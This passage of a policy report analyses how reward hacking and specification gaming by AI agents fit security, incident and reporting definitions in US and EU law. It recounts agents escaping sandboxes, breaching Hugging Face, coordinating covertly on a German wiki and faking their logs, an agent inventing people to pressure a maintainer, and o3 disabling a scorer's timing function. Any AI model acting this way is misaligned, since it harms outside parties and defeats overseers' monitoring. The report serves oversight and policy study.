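
The last test is for resistance to injected instructions, the subject of NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The assessor might hide a line in a supplier's delivery note that tells the agent to email out the customer list, then record how often the agent obeys. NIST reports that CAISI has also worked with Gray Swan, the UK institute and several AI developers on a large public competition in which people invented such attacks. The agent in the cold store could ignore every one of these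 attacks and get a perfect score, but the problem is its owner's instruction, which it follows more faithfully when it ignores outsiders.

### Looking for an insider

Some of the filings proposed tests for agents that misbehave with valid access. Mallah (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *NIST RFI Response*, calls such an agent a "synthetic insider threat". He argues that ordinary adversarial testing will by definition miss this kind of agent, because the agent takes no unauthorized action. He recommends that assessors watch it covertly over a long period in realistic conditions, checking whether it gathers more data or credentials than its tasks require, shapes what its overseers see, tries to survive a shutdown, or underperforms when it suspects a test.

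This would test the cold store case much better, since the log shapes what the manager sees. The other signs are typical of an agent with plans of its own. An assessor looking for that kind of agent could easily clear this one, which doesn't seek credentials and wouldn't resist being switched off. Mallah also asks for explicit controls on evaluation cheating and says benchmark results obtained without them aren't valid, which brings CAISI's measurement concern into a security assessment.

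Hayum and colleagues recommend reviewing an agent's written reasoning and having people check its work at intervals. They say both can reveal a misaligned agent as well as a compromised one. A manager who sees 12 readings of 4°C will approve them, so the check helps only if someone asks where the readings came from. The agent's reasoning might mention the sixth sensor, but the UK institute's tests suggest that nobody should rely on this.

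They also suggest generating several possible actions and treating it as evidence of compromise if all of them look suspicious, which could mislead an assessor. An uncompromised agent with a bad target may well propose avoiding the sixth sensor every time. The security team would then look for a hijacker while the food by the door continued to warm.

Mallah and the Frontier Model Forum also disagree about what should do the checking. Mallah wants fixed rules outside the model as the main defence, with AI supervisors only as a supplement, arguing that a rule "cannot be deceived because it does not reason". The Forum wants fixed controls combined with defences that reason. For gaming, the combination seems right, because finding new tricks takes judgement. A rule that every sensor must report twice a day would be enough in the cold store, but someone has to discover the trick before they can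 write the rule.

### Whether falsified work breaches integrity

A security specialist could reply that none of this needs a new category. Integrity means keeping data sound, and a false entry in a temperature log is corrupt data. On this view, invented readings are a security failure even though the agent had permission to write in the log.

The reply is partly right. NIST's glossary of security terms takes its definition of integrity from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), the US law on the security of government systems. Under that definition, integrity means guarding against "improper information modification or destruction", and it includes authenticity. Unlike the definition in AI 100-2e2025, it doesn't mention an attacker, so the two lead to different conclusions about the cold store.

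| How the agent reaches 100 per cent | Breach of integrity under FISMA's definition? | Integrity violation in AI 100-2e2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes 8°C to 4°C in the log | Yes, it has improperly modified information | No, there is no attacker |
| Enters 4°C without taking a reading | Probably, because the entry passes for a measurement and isn't one | No, there is no attacker |
| Reads only the five cold sensors | No, every entry is genuine and accurate | No, there is no attacker |

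The reply works against falsification, provided the assessor uses the older, broader definition. It doesn't work against the agent that avoids the sixth sensor, even though the food is just as warm and the log is just as misleading. That agent is also the most similar of the three to the CoastRunners boat, whose points were all genuine.

Coding agents produce the same range of cases. One that writes "all tests passed" over a record of failures has falsified information. It is harder to accuse the agents that CAISI caught adding logic to suit particular tests, because they wrote code, as they were supposed to, and their record of passing tests was true. An agent that disables a check falls between these cases. It has modified something, but whether the change was "improper" depends on whether the word refers to the agent's permissions or the developer's wishes. An assessor who chooses the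 second reading can classify much more gaming under integrity, but will need evidence of what the developer wanted, which a security assessment doesn't normally collect.

Even a clear breach of integrity may not count as an incident. Anthropic notes that the official definition centres on events that jeopardise one of the three properties "without lawful authority", and the distributor gave its agent authority to write in the log. But FISMA's definition has a second branch, which Anthropic does not address: an event also counts if it violates security policies or acceptable use policies. If a company's policy forbade agents to enter readings they had not taken, a false entry would be an incident whatever access the agent had. To cover the avoided sensor, the policy would have to require the agent to read all six, and a company that foresaw the need for that rule could have put it in the agent's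 instructions.

NIST discussed incidents at a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the resulting report covers harm from malfunction and unintended actions as well as from attacks, and the planned work includes updating SP 800-61. By October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) had defined an incident as depending on whether anyone instructed the agent to act as it did.

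## July to September 2026: agents attack outside systems and reporting laws are tested

In July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for public use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) named reward hacking as a primary driver of the attack and illustrated the term with the boat-racing agent from 2016. Several laws already required developers to report serious AI incidents, but it was doubtful whether any covered this one.

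### From a test to another company's servers

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In its benchmark, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a program and retrieve a flag, much as in Cybench. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left off safeguards it applies to its products. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computers with no direct internet access, and intended them to work separately.

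The agents found flaws in an internal service for installing software and used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then searched for answers on outside services, including Hugging Face, where they entered the servers and took some private data. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, also copied private evaluation data into a public data set. METR (2026), which investigated with the nonprofit Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which 700 joined the attack.

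The difficulty of the test seems to have contributed. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but some had read the benchmark's public code, which also checks whether an agent used the intended weakness to get the flag. In many cases, agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy this check, but OpenAI's internal version did not include it, so they gained no points.

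This complicates the usual advice to close loopholes in the grader. Checking how an agent reached its answer makes the score more accurate, but an agent that can't solve the task honestly may then look for answers elsewhere. OpenAI now also plans to reward models for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely.

### A German wiki and a British test

Starting in May, other OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers, as a message board for about two months. Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Reuters, 4 September) that outside researchers had found more than 15,000 of the agents' edits. The agents shared ways to cheat on tasks, bypass OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents created backups.

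*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that these agents were working on a web research benchmark with supposedly controlled web access. Anyone may edit the wiki, so the agents could post there without breaking in. The researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site itself. An outside security expert called this attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputed. Fortune (2026) later reported that agents had reached 12 more websites. In one case, they requested a single university news page tens of thousands of times and left a user's access key in a public log.

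The UK's AISI discovered a separate incident on 28 July, when its security staff noticed data leaving a research system. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge by seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2, in one of its 35. Most of the 19 came from a single agent's sustained effort, so the number of runs is a better measure of how common the behaviour was.

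In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything. It also had not told them to leave real people alone. Some prompts were misconfigured, which made the task seem impossible within its proper scope. That doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had everything they needed.

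### One definition in three states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of "critical safety incident".

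Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. None of the summer's incidents came close to causing such harm. The fourth requires no injury, but an event must meet all of its conditions.

| Condition | Hugging Face breach | German wiki | UK test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer | Arguably | Arguably | No, it deceived outsiders |
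| It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | Yes, if the first condition holds | Probably, if the first condition holds | No |
| This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| The manner shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed | Hard to show | Disputable, since the attempt failed |

Commentators disagree about the exception for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly. Their reading fits the wording better, because the exception covers tests designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit attacks on the software in its tasks.

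Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before the public knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR reported in August that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This finding makes it considerably easier to argue that the agents deceived OpenAI to defeat its monitoring.

Arnold and Llerena considered the last condition the hardest to meet, because the breach injured nobody, caused limited financial loss and was far from causing mass casualties. But in August OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that current capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible. A regulator could cite this as evidence that the risk had increased, although OpenAI was not using the statute's definition of catastrophe.

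California officials took the opposite view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their findings. OpenAI had traced the breach to its agents on 20 July, so any report would have been due by 4 August, about three weeks before the findings appeared. A developer may therefore have to decide whether an incident is reportable before it has established the facts needed to decide. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce those facts.

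The wiki meets the first three conditions at least as well as the breach does. Its agents exchanged ways to avoid detection, and nobody had designed the web research test to elicit that behavior. But these exchanges on a programming site fall well short of demonstrating a risk of mass death or a billion dollars in damage.

The British incident involved the clearest deception of the three but fits the definition worst, because the agent deceived a software maintainer and the law covers deception of the developer. The law also requires only developers to report, so a government institute that saw such behaviour in its own tests would not have had to report it.

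New York's and Illinois's laws would give the same answers because they use the same definition. OpenAI has backed both laws, which carry stronger requirements than California's, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Those requirements don't make an event reportable if it falls outside the definition. Arnold and Llerena also warn that some state laws restrict how states may share assessments of models that companies use internally. Evidence of deception that isn't a reportable incident could therefore remain "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

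An assessor could also use SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the summary by Inside Global Tech (2025), the framework covers risks from internal use and procedures for responding to critical safety incidents. The assessor could compare OpenAI's framework with what its staff did when they first saw agents on the internet. The state attorney general, who can seek civil penalties under SB 53, has announced an investigation into the breach.

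### Article 55 and the filing over the wiki

The EU's definition is broader and doesn't depend on deception. Article 55 of the AI Act obliges the developers of systemic-risk models to tell the AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay". Under the Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
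- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds reporting deadlines. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* lists them as five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The attack on Hugging Face was plainly a cybersecurity breach, but TNW notes that Article 55 applies only once a developer has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible. An assessor could argue that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but a report limited to Sol would leave out most of the attack.

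The reporting deadlines fit the wiki incident less well. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a wiki full of agents is neither clearly a security breach nor clearly a serious harm. A moderator had to delete pages, but nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did lasting damage.

OpenAI nevertheless filed an incident report about it. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed the filing on 7 September but would not disclose when the report had arrived. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed before or after the Reuters story, or whether it met the "without undue delay" standard for events that began in May.

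The filing doesn't settle whether the wiki legally counts as a serious incident, because a company may report a doubtful case to be safe. OpenAI had some reason to do so, since in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete information.

The Commission had published a reporting template in November 2025, with guidance on what to include. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said companies must be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they intend to take. The code also requires signatories to describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause. Arnold and Llerena describe the American state laws as requiring little more than a date and a brief summary. Such a summary could truthfully record unauthorized access to a server without mentioning specification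 gaming, while an adequate analysis of the cause would have to explain that the agents were after test answers.

Neither system helps much if the developer doesn't notice the incident. Hugging Face detected the July attack on its own servers and announced it on 16 July, three days before an OpenAI security alert led to the agents' discovery. Outside researchers publicized the wiki.

### What the word "misalignment" changed

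OpenAI has confirmed that it categorized the two episodes differently. In a statement of 5 September, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces in full, the company said it "followed a traditional security incident response playbook" for the Hugging Face breach because the breach affected the security of OpenAI and others. It said it worked with Hugging Face immediately and disclosed its role the next day. It considered the wiki episode "an instance of misalignment similar to the ones we'd shared". OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment largely as a research question, to cover in publications such as the reports that accompany new models.

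The category therefore affected who learned what and when. OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, one day after discovering the connection, and kept updating the announcement. It did not publicly confirm the wiki episode until the day after the Reuters story.

In its defence, OpenAI had already published examples of agents using the internet in unintended ways. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), for instance, describes new kinds of failure in a model OpenAI was using internally, and how the company paused access. TNW objects that OpenAI disclosed categories of risk while withholding specific cases. That objection is hard to answer from the point of view of the wiki's moderator, who could not have learned from a general description whose agents were filling the site.

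Another difference, besides the label, was that Hugging Face had announced its breach five days before OpenAI did, so OpenAI could hardly have kept that attack secret. Sources told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it secret. Four people described resistance within the company, including from legal advisers, to a wider investigation. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. The public evidence can't show whether OpenAI stayed silent because of the research label or used the label afterward to justify its silence.

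Treating the matter as a security issue also let responders fix the service without understanding the agents' behaviour. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity caused an outage, the security team opened an incident. It removed exposed credentials, blocked a known flaw and later rebuilt the affected service. The rebuild incidentally erased the message board, but the people leading the response didn't understand what the agents had been using it for. Evaluations resumed, and the agents had a new board by 8 July.

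The security team had repaired the service but hadn't addressed the agents' reason for misusing it. An investigator who suspected gaming would also have asked why the agents were using the internet, and the unsolved tasks would have been an obvious place to look. OpenAI already had a monitor that reads models' written reasoning and could have helped, but wasn't running it on these evaluations. OpenAI calculates that the monitor's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

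On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out which examples the company will disclose and what each report will contain. It came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process for reporting safety issues internally. OpenAI now has a way to report a case like the wiki even if it doesn't look like a security breach. But the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI can change it.

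### How the OECD's monitor classed reward hacking

The OECD runs a public monitor that collects news of AI failures and sorts them mainly by consequence. A failure is an "incident" if it has caused harm and a "hazard" if it could plausibly cause harm. The monitor's explanations are AI-generated, and the OECD warns that they don't represent its official views.

The OECD classifies reward hacking as a hazard in its entry *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research*. In that experiment, Claude agents did better than human researchers on an alignment problem but also found ways to game it. The OECD describes the gaming as a malfunction or unintended use that might lead to harm, and says it is not an incident because no actual harm occurred.

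OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) classifies the wiki takeover and the Hugging Face attack as an incident because the agents harmed a community and property. The monitor can therefore put the same kind of behaviour in either class, depending on what it damaged. That is reasonable in a record of harm, but anyone who wanted to know how often models game their objectives would have to search both classes, and would still miss every case that never reached the news.

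The details are unreliable as well. The incident entry calls the wiki "critical online infrastructure", although it was a dormant site for programmers. Under the EU's definition, an event is reportable if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The monitor's other entries for the wiki also give different years. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the takeover to spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates it to May 2023. Anyone counting entries would record one takeover several times, in three different years.

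### Proposals to widen the duty to report

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had supported only after the governor signed it. The company wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development. TNW reports that OpenAI defined serious incidents narrowly, as behaviour that could get past an outside organization's defences and expose its confidential information.

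The Hugging Face breach easily meets that definition. The wiki incident probably doesn't, because the site let anyone edit it and the agents were not after its confidential information. The British case is less certain. Malicious code in a public project could expose its users' data, but the agent never got the code approved. The amendment would thus make security breaches reportable but leave out most gaming that doesn't cause one. The monitoring requirement could still be useful, because a company looking for break-ins is likely to notice other gaming too.

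On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had already called for a duty to disclose hacks by agents. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supported SB 53, welcomed OpenAI's recognition that a model can be dangerous before release, but mocked parts of the company's account of its own record. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog the Midas Project, also wants broader laws, and told Nolan that "voluntary disclosure has its limits".

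The main objection is cost. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, says that extra staff and monitoring would burden smaller developers and protect established ones. He concedes that the safeguards might still be necessary. The objection is weaker while the law requires only companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million to publish a safety framework. It would be stronger if California extended the new requirements to smaller firms.

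Arnold and Llerena propose that developers instead report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in a dangerous field, or a failure of safety measures. Loss of control or deception would still be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. This would cover the breach and very probably the wiki. It could also overwhelm a small state office if it applied to every unexpected shortcut in training. To limit the burden, they suggest that developers report less urgent events periodically, in aggregated and anonymous form where appropriate, and that regulators be able to adjust the categories as some kinds of incident become familiar.

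They also want regulators to be able to investigate. METR and Redwood could examine the breach only because OpenAI let them, and only on OpenAI's terms. According to Mission Local, those terms limited the review to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The first sightings, in May, fell outside that period. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits. Some members of Congress who opposed it, including Ro Khanna, still prefer federal regulation.

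OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, when it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act. Newsom's office defended SB 53 in September as a law "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". At a hearing in late October, lawmakers questioned AI executives and experts and called for "comprehensive" safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). The gap remained in November, when *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) said California had yet to ensure, among other things, that the government gets sufficient information about serious incidents.

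## October 2026: US agencies define incidents by what the agent was authorised to do

In mid-October 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and NIST published a definition of an AI incident that, unlike the state laws, requires neither deception nor injury. It appears in their key practices, a voluntary guide for organizations that train and test AI agents. NIST contributed through its AI centre, formerly CAISI and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). As Johnson (2026) explains in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, "super intelligence" (SI) is the government's preferred term for AI, so the term "SI agent" does not imply that an agent outperforms people.

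### The AI system as the source of an incident

Earlier federal work mostly treated the AI system as the target of an attack. SecurityWeek describes a CISA exercise on incidents that jeopardize the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of connected systems and information. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), presented at NIST's workshop in May 2026, still matched the working definition to cases where AI is the "victim or target". The slides also mentioned AI as a deceiver that serves an attacker or a defender. Neither description covers an agent that breaks into a company unprompted to find the answers to a test.

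In a footnote to the October guide, the agencies explain that a control incident originates in the AI system itself, while a cybersecurity incident is defined by the systems or data it threatens. One event can be both, as when an agent enters another company's server. But a control incident may have nothing to do with computer security. The agencies' examples include moving physical machinery, contacting outsiders, making payments, and "exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error". The last example comes close to specification gaming, because a badly written grader is a weakness introduced by human error.

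### What each word covers

A control incident happens when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed these limits to define the task's intended scope or to ensure human oversight.

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. The agencies consider an agent that obeys a prompt injection or a planted backdoor to be acting on instructions, so they don't treat those actions as the primary cause of a control incident. The definition therefore singles out the risk from uncompromised models, which was the last of three risks in NIST's January request for information. If one agent posts a trick on a shared message board and another agent copies it, the copy probably still counts as uninstructed, because neither the operator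 nor an attacker suggested it.

The word excludes very little else, because operators give agents a goal and let them choose the steps. Nearly everything an agent does is therefore uninstructed, including its legitimate work, so the rest of the definition has to distinguish that work from incidents.

The agencies set no fixed threshold for "significant". They say severity depends on factors such as what the agent did and how far it affected internal or external systems, and they list severity scores as an area for future work. Until such scores exist, each organization sets its own criteria. "Significant" describes the action rather than any harm, so a serious breach of limits can count as significant even if it affects nobody outside the organization.

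The NSA (2026) press release paraphrases the definition in a way that would change what counts as an incident. It describes significant actions "with real-world impacts" that are outside the "user's intent". Requiring real-world impacts could exclude an agent that only disabled its monitor during a closed test. Replacing the operator's policies with the user's intent would include much everyday specification gaming, such as code that passes its tests without working. Assessors should use the guide's wording instead.

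To "compromise" a limit, an agent has to breach or weaken it. The guide has a separate category, the near-miss, for events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. If an agent looked for a way out of its sandbox and found none, the event would probably be a near-miss, unless the operator had forbidden the agent to look.

The word "implicit" matters most for gaming because it covers unwritten limits. In Anthropic's calendar-invitation example, nobody had forbidden the agent to edit invitations, but withholding email access implied that it should not send messages. The October definition thus provides the category that Anthropic had found missing from NIST's documents, at least where the permissions themselves imply a limit.

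The definition is less clear about how far implicit policies extend. If they include everything the designers wanted, the CoastRunners boat broke an implicit policy to finish the race, and the definition covers almost all specification gaming by agents. The wording favours a narrower reading, since the operator must have "imposed" the policy. It would be odd to say that OpenAI's researchers imposed a rule against circling in a lagoon when they had not thought of that possibility.

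The guide's definitions also don't include "operator". If a bank connects a developer's model to its payment system, either company might be the operator, and their policies may differ. After the May workshop, NIST listed clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

### A permitted edit, a forbidden search and a break-in

Suppose three coding agents must fix a bug in a program. The first has permission to edit every file, and it changes the expected answer in a failing test instead of fixing the bug. The second finds a solution online, although its instructions forbid this. The third breaks into another organization's server to look for the solution.

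| What the agent does | Does it compromise a limit? | Is it significant? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a test it may edit | Only if the test serves as a control for human oversight | Depends on what the test protects | Probably not |
| Looks up answers against the rules | Yes, an explicit policy on the task's scope | Doubtful for a single search | Depends on the operator's criteria |
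| Enters another organization's system | Yes, at least an implicit policy | Yes | Yes |

All three actions are uninstructed, so the results depend on the limits and on how serious the breach is.

To record the edited test as an incident, an assessor would have to rely on the phrase about human oversight. If a manager approves each release because the tests pass, the tests are a control that the agent has weakened. The company could reply that it allowed the agent to edit tests because programmers have to update them whenever the software changes. That would be hard to rebut unless the company had also told the agent never to change a test merely to make it pass.

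Whether the online search was authorised depends largely on whether the prompt bans it, which the NIST centre's own Cybench prompt had not done. An agent that searches despite a ban breaches an explicit policy, even if it finds nothing. If there is no ban, an assessor would have to argue that everyone understands that looking up the answers is not allowed in a test. That argument is reasonable, but some of the models that the UK institute caught cheating said their actions were allowed.

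The break-in is a control incident regardless of the agent's goal. An assessor doesn't have to show that the agent deceived its developer, as they would under the state laws, or that anyone was harmed. The attack by agents on Hugging Face in July would easily meet this definition.

### What organizations should record and report

The ten practices follow the stages of ordinary incident management. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the federal AI Action Plan, which asked the government to build AI into "existing incident response doctrine". The agencies therefore draw on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 and its incident response guide, SP 800-61, and cite the relevant parts beside individual recommendations.

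| Stage | Practices | Records an assessor could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Design technical controls; make staff and the organization ready to respond | The agent's instructions and permissions, severity criteria, results of drills |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; validate and secure the monitors | Alerts, near-misses, tests of what the monitors miss |
| Respond | Collect, retain and analyse evidence; stop the activity | Logs and transcripts, the time of the shutdown |
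| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume | What changed, and who approved the restart |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; share information publicly | Who learned what, and when |

To prepare for incidents, the agencies recommend that organizations limit network access to a list of approved destinations where possible, restrict communication between agents to intended channels, and look for places where agents could leave themselves messages or copies. They also advise organizations to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

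The recommendation on this list that matters most for specification gaming is that operators should give agents instructions that clearly identify the scope of the task and any restrictions. An assessor can compare this written scope with the transcript, much as an EU official could use the model specification that the code of practice requires. This recommendation is also the only one of the guide's ten technical controls for which the guide cites no existing framework. Cybersecurity practitioners have long experience with controlling access to files, but much less with telling a capable worker which ways of reaching a goal are unacceptable.

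The agencies warn against relying solely on other AI systems to watch the agents, according to Johnson. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading developers relied almost entirely on such systems because the volume of data was so large. Some of the developers' researchers thought that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened over the summer. The number of control incidents a company reports therefore depends heavily on its monitors, and a company with poor ones could report few incidents even if it had many.

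The advice on evidence addresses the kind of mistake that led OpenAI to lose the agents' message board in July. An organization that kept such a board could use it to find out what the agents were trying to achieve. The recovery practice, however, concerns containment. A developer could satisfy it by strengthening the sandbox, then resume training with the same reward that had led the agents to look for a way out.

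According to Johnson, the guide also recommends that executives, once they know the risks, personally take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. It recommends partnering with independent external auditors too. Critics have asked why Anthropic and OpenAI depend on small organizations such as METR and Redwood Research instead of established incident response firms. These firms probably know more about intrusions, but investigating gaming also requires someone who can read transcripts and work out which score the agents were pursuing.

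### An incident depends on the operator's rules

The agencies' definition requires neither an attacker nor proven harm, two requirements that kept specification gaming out of earlier security documents. Assessors can therefore record an agent's first step outside its authorised limits before it injures anyone, and near-misses allow an even earlier warning. Responders can also act before determining whether the agent deceived anyone, a question OpenAI needed weeks to investigate after the July breach.

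The drawback of this definition is that the operator's own rules largely determine what counts as an incident. Suppose two companies each run the same agent 1,000 times on the same tasks, and it looks up answers online in 40 of each company's runs. If one company forbids this and the other has no rule about internet use, the first records up to 40 incidents and the second records none. The stricter company looks worse even though the agent behaved identically. Assessors would therefore need to compare companies' rules before comparing their incident counts.

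A company could also reduce its incident count by writing a vaguer scope. The guide discourages this by calling for clear instructions and including implicit policies, but the company usually decides what its implicit policies were. An outside auditor who can see the transcripts could challenge that decision.

Gaming that breaks no policy is not a control incident, even when the operator is honest and careful. The agent in the cold store that reads only the five cold sensors is allowed to choose its sensors, and its log is accurate. The food by the door spoils, but there is no control incident to report unless someone had told the agent to check all six sensors or the company could show that everyone understood it should.

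The guide's narrow definition of an incident is reasonable because the guide is for emergencies. Someone deciding at night whether to shut down a thousand agents needs a test based on limits the organization has already set, and has no time to reconstruct what the designers would have wanted. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) notes that the guide is meant especially for unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards, where a shutdown may be urgent. Organizations therefore need another process for gamed scores that don't require a shutdown.

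### Reactions up to December 2026

Johnson called the guide the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity advice on the environments where developers test models. The guide is voluntary, as is the framework for testing models' hacking abilities that the White House completed in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

The sharpest criticism came in December, when Parnes (2026) objected in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guide leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The guide does recommend that organizations coordinate with affected parties and set up channels for outsiders to report incidents, but this advice is voluntary, so victims can't compel a company to follow it.

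*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two slow disclosures from before the guide appeared. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment. Fischer and Presta conclude that companies still decide how, when and what to report, and that no US federal law clearly requires them to report such breakouts. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office judged OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach insufficient and opened an investigation, although it is unclear whether the AI Act required OpenAI to file the report.

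By early December, there was little evidence that organizations had adopted the practices. The NSA urged every organization that uses these systems to implement them. Nozomi Networks' *Applying CAISSI Super Intelligence Incident Readiness Guidance to OT* (2026) matched the practices to inventory, anomaly detection and network visibility, but the company sells tools for these, so this is better evidence of marketing than of how developers handle incidents.

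Other governments issued similar advice. Australia's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, explains how to contain "unexpected or unauthorised AI agent activity" during tests of cyber abilities. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. This sensibly supplements the American advice on clear instructions, because a written rule helps an assessor recognize a breach but may not prevent one. *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines* (Kervin, 2026) reported new Canadian federal recommendations on restricting agents' access and limiting the damage they can do. Both countries were addressing containment, but that doesn't establish that either had adopted the American definition of an incident.

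## How closely the documents follow the research

Official texts on specification gaming have lagged behind the research by a few months to more than seven years. Later experiments strongly support some of their advice but barely support other parts.

### From seven years to six months

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared in June 2016. ISO published TR 5469, with its paragraph on reward hacking, in January 2024. Two countermeasures much like the paper's therefore took seven years and seven months to reach an international document on functional safety. Part of the delay was procedural, since Egawa and Mariani were already presenting the draft in 2022.

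METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published on 5 June 2025, described models that rewrote scoring code or found stored answers instead of solving their tasks. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip, o3 searched the running scorer for the correct answer and returned it. It also disabled the function that let the scorer measure the time taken, which made its program seem almost infinitely fast.

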